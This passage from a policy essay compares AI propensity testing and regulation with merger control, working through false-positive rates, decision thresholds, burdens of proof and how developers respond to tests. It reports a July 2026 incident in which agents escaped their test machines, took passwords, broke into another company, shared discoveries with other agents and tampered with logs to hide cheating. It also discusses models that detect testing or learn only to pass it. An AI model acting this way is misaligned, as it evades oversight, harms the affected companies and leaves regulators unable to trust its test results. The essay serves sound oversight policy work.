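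Searching logs can also miss incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents, then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no others as severe. The logs must also be kept where agents can't alter them. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents in the July incident tried to tamper with logs to make a scoring program accept their cheating. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with its coding model, most of the logs belong to other people.

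Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time on the market than from one model to the next. Comparing the old agent's rate in March with the new one's in June could therefore mislead, just as comparing coffee prices before and after a merger can. Suppose the old agent deletes backups in 6 of every 10,000 tasks in March. In June, half the customers, chosen at random, have the new version, which also deletes backups in 6, while the old version now does so in 9, perhaps because disks are fuller. Comparing the two versions in June shows that the update cut deletions by a third, which comparing the old version in March with the new one in June would miss.

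**An independent body.** Anthropic discovered the set of transcripts it had missed while it was collecting material to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside check was useful before the check had even begun. But METR's access depends on what each company agrees to:

- For the July incident, three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and looked mostly at one week of activity, according to the statement reposted by beSpacific (2026).
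- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned how far AI speeds up research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

Anthropic said the redactions covered information that could help its competitors, which is a fair concern. A public body with the legal right to see everything could publish only the forecasts, the outcomes and the errors. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. This log could include incidents that a random sample misses.

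### Faults that developers fix first

The programme would face a version of the blocked-merger problem. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of the server agent and five of them delete backups. The developer retrains those five until they stop, then releases all ten. In real use, none of them deletes backups. A researcher who compared the original scores with the outcomes would conclude that the test was worthless, although it had prevented five bad releases.

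Registering a forecast for the final, repaired version removes part of the confusion, but it doesn't show what the unrepaired versions would have done. A blocked merger never produces any prices to study, but the unrepaired model still exists and can be tested. The independent body could run it on recorded customer tasks, with imitation tools, and count the deletions. After July 2026, nobody should do this on a poorly isolated machine. The test would only be a simulation, but it would still give better evidence than anything economists have about mergers that never happened.

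A developer who retrains a model until it passes a particular test may have removed the harmful tendency or only taught the model to pass that test. Cotra says it is hard to tell which of these explains companies' published alignment scores. The independent body should therefore keep some tests secret, use them only on finished versions, and replace them regularly.

### Catastrophes that leave no series of outcomes

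The programme would record hundreds of deleted backups a year, but it might record only one catastrophe, or none until it was too late to be useful. If 60 advanced models are used without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 percent on the risk per model, which is too high to be reassuring. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 models without a catastrophe, and the last of those models would have little in common with the first.

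American nuclear regulators have a similar problem because reactor meltdowns are very rare. They study *precursors*, such as a failed pump or a lost power supply, and estimate how close each one came to damaging the reactor core. An AI regulator could likewise count how often agents leave their test machines, obtain passwords they shouldn't have, or hide what they have done. These events happen often enough that the regulator could check forecasts of them. If a forecaster gets them badly wrong, the regulator has no reason to trust that forecaster's predictions of rarer, more serious harms.

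Combining the odds of each step is the hard part, because agents can share what they find. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping its test machine, and an escaped agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking into another company, the chance of both is one in a million. A thousand agents working separately would almost certainly cause no break-in. But in July 2026, when one agent found a way out or a working password, it posted the discovery where hundreds of others could use it. Multiplying the odds for a single agent would therefore have given a figure that was far too low.

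## Setting the threshold, the burden and the consequence

Even if regulators had a long record of how often a propensity test is wrong, someone would still have to decide what happens to a system that fails it. That depends on how likely a system that fails is to be dangerous, and on how much harm would come from restricting a safe system or allowing a dangerous one. Developers will also respond to the rule the legislature picks, sometimes in ways that don't make their systems safer.

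### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose developers submit 100 server agents for testing, and 5 of them delete backups often enough to count as dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous agents and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 4 dangerous agents and 9.5 harmless ones, so a flagged agent has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous.

This figure is low, even though the test gives the right answer for about 90 of the 100 agents, because there are 19 harmless agents for every dangerous one. A small error rate among the harmless agents therefore produces more false flags than there are dangerous agents.

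Frank Easterbrook (1984) used almost the same numbers in *The Limits of Antitrust*. He considered "tying" arrangements, in which a company sells one product only to customers who buy another. If 5 percent of these arrangements were harmful and courts made mistakes 10 percent of the time, courts would condemn about twice as many good arrangements as bad ones.

A regulator can do better by retesting the agents that fail the first test. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it will flag 3.2 of the 4 dangerous agents and only 0.95 of the 9.5 harmless ones. An agent that fails both tests has a 77 percent chance of being dangerous. But independence is hard to achieve. Two tests that use the same innocent-sounding name for the forbidden tool will probably make the same mistakes, and the second will add little.

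Testing fewer harmless agents also makes a flag more likely to be right. Easterbrook wanted courts to ask at the start whether a company had any market power, because a company without it can't hurt competition however hard it tries. Similarly, a regulator could first ask whether a server agent can reach the backups at all. If 60 of the harmless agents can't, the regulator tests only the remaining 40 agents and gets 4 correct flags and 3.5 wrong ones. The chance that a flag is right rises from 30 to 53 percent without any improvement in the test.

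All these figures are invented, and nobody has good ones for real models. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a mathematical model of how the law can keep human oversight of AI effective, has a similar problem. Its formulas need the probability that someone could prove an AI system's error in court, but no benchmark, certified procedure or codified standard of evidence lets anyone derive that probability from an audit report.

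### How high the probability has to be

Let *p* be the probability that an agent is dangerous. If the regulator leaves the agent alone, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a missed danger. If the regulator acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × the cost of acting against a harmless agent. Acting is better when the first figure is larger, and rearranging gives

act if *p* > cost of wrongful action / (cost of wrongful action + cost of wrongful inaction)

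Suppose briefly delaying a harmless agent causes a loss of 1 unit, banning a harmless agent causes a loss of 50, and missing a dangerous one causes a loss of 20. A delay is then better than leaving the agent alone if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. For a ban, the threshold is 50/70, or about 71 percent. The flagged agent's 30 percent chance of being dangerous therefore justifies a delay but not a ban. Leaving it alone has an expected loss of about 5.9 units, compared with 0.7 for delaying it and 35 for banning it.

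With these error rates and costs, one flag supports a delay but not a ban if between about 0.6 and 24 percent of agents are dangerous. A regulator can therefore choose between the two without a precise base rate, as long as they know that dangerous agents are uncommon but not extraordinarily rare.

The formula gives the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" only if the two mistakes are equally harmful. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) asks how strong the evidence should be to maximise social welfare, and finds that the answer depends on factors "almost entirely distinct" from those behind the traditional standards. In basic settings, the main factor is the trade-off between deterring harmful conduct and discouraging useful conduct.

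Judges have tried such formulas before. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, a contract dispute between a medical supplier and a distributor it had dropped, Richard Posner (1986) compared the same two expected costs to decide when a court should grant a preliminary injunction. *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure* calls the attempt "an abomination in theory and practice" and urges courts to resist quantifying procedure any further.

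That criticism has some force when a judge must invent numbers for things nobody can measure. It is weaker if the legislature sets the relative costs in advance and the judge decides only how likely the danger is, which judges do anyway. The gap between 5 and 71 percent is also wide enough to allow for rough estimates.

### What catastrophic stakes change

The loss from a missed danger affects the result most. The table holds the loss from a wrongful ban at 50 and varies only the damage that a dangerous agent would do.

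| Cost of a missed danger | Probability needed for a ban | Ban an agent that failed (30%)? | Ban an untested agent (5%)? | Ban an agent that passed (1.2%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71% | No | No | No |
| 100 | 33% | No | No | No |
| 200 | 20% | Yes | No | No |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One failed test is enough for a ban if the harm from missing a dangerous agent is set above about 119. At 1,000, the regulator should keep every agent off the market until it passes. At 5,000, it should ban even the agents that pass, because one in five dangerous agents passes the test. The test result then makes no difference, and the decision depends entirely on a guess about the size of the harm.

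Even when the possible harm is catastrophic, however, the case for a ban depends largely on how well milder measures work. Suppose a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000, and a delay with closer testing prevents 90 percent of the expected harm. For an agent that has failed once, the expected loss is about 30 with the delay and about 35 with a ban, so the delay is slightly better. If the delay prevents only 80 percent of the harm, its expected loss rises to 60 and the ban is better.

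### Which mistake is worse

Easterbrook argued that antitrust courts should lean towards permitting doubtful conduct. He wanted the law to minimise the total cost of harmful practices that escape condemnation, good practices that courts condemn or deter, and the legal system itself. He gave several reasons for this leniency. Most cooperation between businesses is beneficial. A monopolist's high prices attract competitors who eventually bring prices down, while a mistaken Supreme Court precedent can last indefinitely. A good practice may also lower the cost of every unit a company makes, whereas a monopoly does damage only to the extent that it reduces output.

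The idea has been influential. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021) describes it as "woven deeply" into antitrust and applies it to companies such as Google and Amazon.

*Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis* (Baker, 2015) accepts error-cost analysis but rejects the conservative case for less enforcement. Decision theory is neutral on that question, and Baker thinks conservatives reached their conclusions by assuming that harmful conduct is rare and brief. General Motors, IBM and Kodak lost their dominance only after decades. A group of 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990 had lasted more than eight years on average, and antitrust enforcement had ended four fifths of them. Many would presumably have lasted longer if the authorities had waited for competition to end them.

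Baker has the better evidence on this point, and the reply is even stronger for some AI harms. Easterbrook's argument works reasonably well for ordinary server agents, because customers will soon leave an agent that wipes their backups, but a new competitor can't reverse a pandemic. A wrongful condemnation is also easier to correct than in the courts Easterbrook described, because a developer can retrain an agent and test it again within weeks, though a start-up could run out of money before then.

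Even afterwards, people may disagree about which kind of mistake the authorities made. When Spirit Airlines collapsed in 2026, two years after a court blocked its sale to JetBlue, Rose told Congress that "Antitrust did not kill Spirit Airlines." In Rose's account, the decision kept Spirit's low fares available for at least two years longer than the merger would have, and the final cause of the collapse was a jump in jet fuel prices. Someone who thinks passengers would be better off today with a larger JetBlue will count the decision as a false positive.

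### Four ways to give a test result legal force

| Design | Who has to show what | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Report or further tests | Regulator: that the system failed the test | Use now |
| Rebuttable presumption against release | Regulator: the failure. Developer: evidence that the system is safe enough | Use for specific, damaging acts |
| Court order | Regulator: that the system is dangerous | Use only with several kinds of evidence |
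| Safe harbour | Developer: that the system passed | Limited and temporary protection |

**A duty to report or test further** burdens a harmless developer so little that a probability of a few percent is enough to justify it. The test only needs to pick out the systems that deserve a closer look. The merger simulations that Bhattacharya and colleagues tested would be good enough for similar screening, even though they usually predicted too large a price change.

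A duty to notify can have a large effect even if it blocks no deals. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* describes a study of American dialysis clinics, where many purchases were too small to require notification. All else equal, the exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 percent. Exempt purchases that concentrated ownership were followed by more hospital admissions and deaths. The study estimates that the benefits of wider notification would exceed its costs by orders of magnitude, because companies that expect scrutiny propose fewer harmful deals.

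Some reports should quickly lead to a stronger response. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives three conditions that together justify escalating a case before anyone has confirmed harm: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the source of the risk and the resulting damage. An agent about to update the servers of several hundred hospitals could meet all three, the last because its developer can't see inside the hospitals. An agent that tidies one shop's disk would fail the severity condition.

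Under a **presumption against release**, a failed test keeps the system off the market unless the developer rebuts the result. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* reports that some scholars already favour presumptions that an AI system was defective or dangerous, but these are meant to help people who sue after an injury. The injury is itself evidence in those cases, but before release, regulators have only the test result.

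Shifting the burden of proof can achieve little. Suppose the law lets a developer sell a flagged agent if it shows that the agent is more likely than not harmless. A court that considers the base rate would have to allow all 13.5 flagged agents to be sold, because each has a 70 percent chance of being harmless. The presumption matters only if the law also sets a stricter standard, such as requiring the developer to show that the probability of danger is below 5 percent. One clean result on an independent test would lower that probability from 30 to about 9 percent, and two would lower it to about 2 percent.

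A weaker version, like the middle step in *Baker Hughes*, would require the developer only to produce some evidence. The regulator could not then win on a single flag, but it would learn what the developer knows. This version would be useful mainly for getting information, which is probably the right goal for now.

The costs in the formula need proof as well. A developer may argue that a delay would keep customers on an older agent that deletes more backups. Crofts and Hirst (2026) report in *Scale lauded in EU's new merger stance* that some economists and lawyers fear the EU's draft merger guidelines still make benefits harder to prove than harms. *Somewhere Over the Rainbow* argues for judging both "by the same standards of evidence". This is sensible for AI too. A regulator who accepts 1,000 simulated tasks as evidence of a danger shouldn't dismiss a benefit measured on the same tasks.

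If a ban requires a **court order**, the regulator has to prove the danger before the ban takes effect, as American antitrust agencies do. With the original costs, a ban is justified only if the system is at least 71 percent likely to be dangerous. Reaching that probability takes two independent flags. Real use of an earlier version could supply more evidence. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

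Six months may be too short. Significant American merger investigations that ended in the first quarter of 2026 lasted 10.8 months on average, according to Dechert's *DAMITT Q1 2026* (2026), and the average in 2025 was a record 12.3 months. An AI case that took that long would outlast the logs and, quite possibly, the model. The regulator would need an interim order within days, and the court could set a lower threshold for it because the order would last only until the full hearing.

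A safe harbour would give a system that passes the test some protection, such as a promise that the regulator won't delay it. In the example, only 1 of the 86.5 agents that pass is dangerous (1.2 percent), so letting them all go on sale makes sense when the loss from a missed danger is set at 20. But the protection shouldn't cover every later order or lawsuit, because that would shield the dangerous agent and remove the developer's reason to keep looking for faults after the test. It should also end when the developer updates the system or when real use contradicts the result.

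### How developers would respond

Counting a rule's mistakes only among the cases that reach a regulator can be very misleading. Baker imagines very harsh punishments for parking in front of a fire hydrant. Nobody would park there, so courts would never convict an innocent driver, and the rule would look perfect. But the punishments would also deter a doctor who needed to park there to save a life, and the count would miss that mistake.

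The most obvious way for developers to respond to a propensity test is to train the system to pass it. If this lowers the test's detection rate from 80 to 40 percent, 3 dangerous agents pass instead of 1, and the share of dangerous agents among those that pass rises from 1.2 to 3.4 percent. A safe harbour gives developers the strongest reason to train this way, because it offers the largest reward for passing.

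Developers could also retake the test until they pass. A dangerous agent has a 20 percent chance of passing each test, so a developer who makes trivial changes and submits it five times has a 67 percent chance of at least one pass, if the results are independent. The regulator should allow quick retests, out of fairness to developers who have fixed something, but it should count every attempt and ask what changed between them.

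When tests are voluntary, milder consequences for failing produce more evidence, because developers risk less by testing. The developer of a harmless agent has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, so running the test carries an expected loss of 5 units if failure leads to a ban, but 0.1 if it leads to a short delay. Where the potential harm is too great for mild consequences, the tests have to be compulsory, and the law should treat a missing result at least as severely as a failed one.

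Some developers may abandon a release because they fear the review. *Deterrence in Merger Review* (Froeb, Tschantz and Werden, 2024) models the equivalent problem for mergers. The companies know how profitable their deal is and what each stage of review costs, but they can't be sure what the agency or court will decide. The model covers only borderline mergers, and "good" and "harmful" describe a merger's effect on competition as the companies see it.

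| Policy | Harmful mergers completed | Good mergers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 19.3% | 9.2% |
| Agency challenges more mergers | 2.2% | 27.4% |
| Challenges are harder to predict | 24.6% | 13.7% |
| Notification costs five times as much | 17.1% | 13.2% |
| All three changes | 4.4% | 30.4% |

These figures come from assumptions, not data, and Froeb and colleagues were criticising the policies they modelled. Still, the third row is a useful warning about unpredictability. A stricter agency stops more harmful mergers but loses more good ones, and reasonable people can disagree about that trade-off. An unpredictable agency does worse on both counts, because companies propose bad deals in the hope of approval and some companies with good deals don't propose them. A propensity test whose result depends on what the testers count as a tool would have the same two effects.

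Baker adds that mistakes can weaken the incentive to comply. In the example, making an agent safe cuts its chance of failing the test from 80 percent to 10 percent. If the test wrongly flagged 60 percent of harmless agents, making the agent safe would cut that chance only to 60 percent, and some developers would no longer think safety worth paying for.

Nobody knows how many good mergers actual enforcement deters, and people argued about this throughout 2026. American authorities blocked no deals in 2025, and companies abandoned only three because of the FTC's concerns or long reviews, according to A&O Shearman's *Fewer roadblocks for M&A*. Critics see these numbers as a sign of neglect. The American Economic Liberties Project's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Trump Antitrust* (2026) accuses the administration of fostering a record merger wave.

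Others answer that the number of blocked deals shows very little. Berkeley Policy Institute's *What do the numbers reveal on whether merger policy is 'too permissive'* summarises a May 2026 editorial by Selcukhan Unekbas, Bowman Heiden and colleagues, who distinguish two effects that the prohibition rate does not capture. Strict enforcement reduces the number of deals and changes their form, for example when a company hires a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up. *Antitrust regulation to have most suppressive effect on M&A, study says* (Brown, 2026) reports a survey in which 200 senior executives expected antitrust regulation to hold back American deals more than any other factor.

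Executives have an interest in giving that answer, and it is hard to believe that fear of the authorities was stopping many deals during a record merger wave. But Unekbas and colleagues are right that a low prohibition rate could result from either lax enforcement or strong deterrence.

For AI, the change in form may be the more dangerous effect. A developer who fears a release test can keep a risky model for internal use, which is another reason to apply the tests there. Developers should also have to record which models they withheld and why, so that the regulator has some evidence of what its rules deter.

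A flat cost of review deters the least profitable AI releases, whether or not they are dangerous. Merger control has a related problem. Firms propose only mergers they expect to profit from, and the profit can come from greater efficiency or from less competition. In *Proposed Mergers Where Efficiencies Are Needed Most* (2026), Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson show that the proposed mergers that most need efficiencies to offset their harm tend to be the least likely to deliver them, and that a higher hurdle for proposing mergers makes this worse. An AI regulator should therefore keep the basic test cheap and reserve expensive tests for systems that fail it.

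Officials can also deter releases without making a decision. ACT, an industry association, complains in *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026) that when American agencies couldn't finish an investigation in time, they used to send companies letters warning that closing the deal was "at your own risk". A developer who received such a letter about a model would not know whether the regulator would later object to its release. If the regulator misses its deadline, the developer should be free to release the system unless a court has extended the delay.

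### Where the merger comparison breaks down

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so a clean result deserves less trust than a failed one. This weakens safe harbours most, because they rely on clean results. Merger control has less of this problem. Companies may hold their prices down during a review, but the review doesn't change other firms' market shares.

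Merger predictions can also draw on a theory of harm that economists have tested against completed deals, whereas predictions from AI tests depend more on how closely the tests resemble real use. This difference is smaller for newer theories about technology companies. *2023 Merger Guidelines and High Tech Merger Enforcement* (2026) argues that the economics behind the guidelines' novel provisions establishes only "conditional possibilities" of harm, which is less than courts require. A claim that a model is "power-seeking" similarly shows little more than that harm is possible under certain conditions.

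AI systems change quickly, so old evidence about them deserves less trust. Fast retraining means that some delays impose little burden, which lowers the threshold for them. But if a model will be on sale for only six months, a three-month delay takes away half of that time, which raises the threshold.

Irreversible harm is the one difference between AI systems and mergers that clearly calls for a lower threshold. Merger control has a milder version of the problem. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that the American authorities let Facebook buy WhatsApp and sued only years later, after the two had combined. A court can still order a company to sell a business, though this is costly. It can't bring back people who have died or make thousands of strangers delete a model's published weights.

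A lower threshold doesn't make weak evidence stronger. Suppose a worthless test flags 80 percent of both dangerous and harmless agents. An agent that fails still has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, the same as before the test. That is just above the 4.8 percent needed for a delay, so the regulator could delay the agent and cite the test, but it would have the same grounds for delaying every agent without testing any. If the stakes are that high, the legislature should say so openly and make all such systems wait, as merger law does with large deals.
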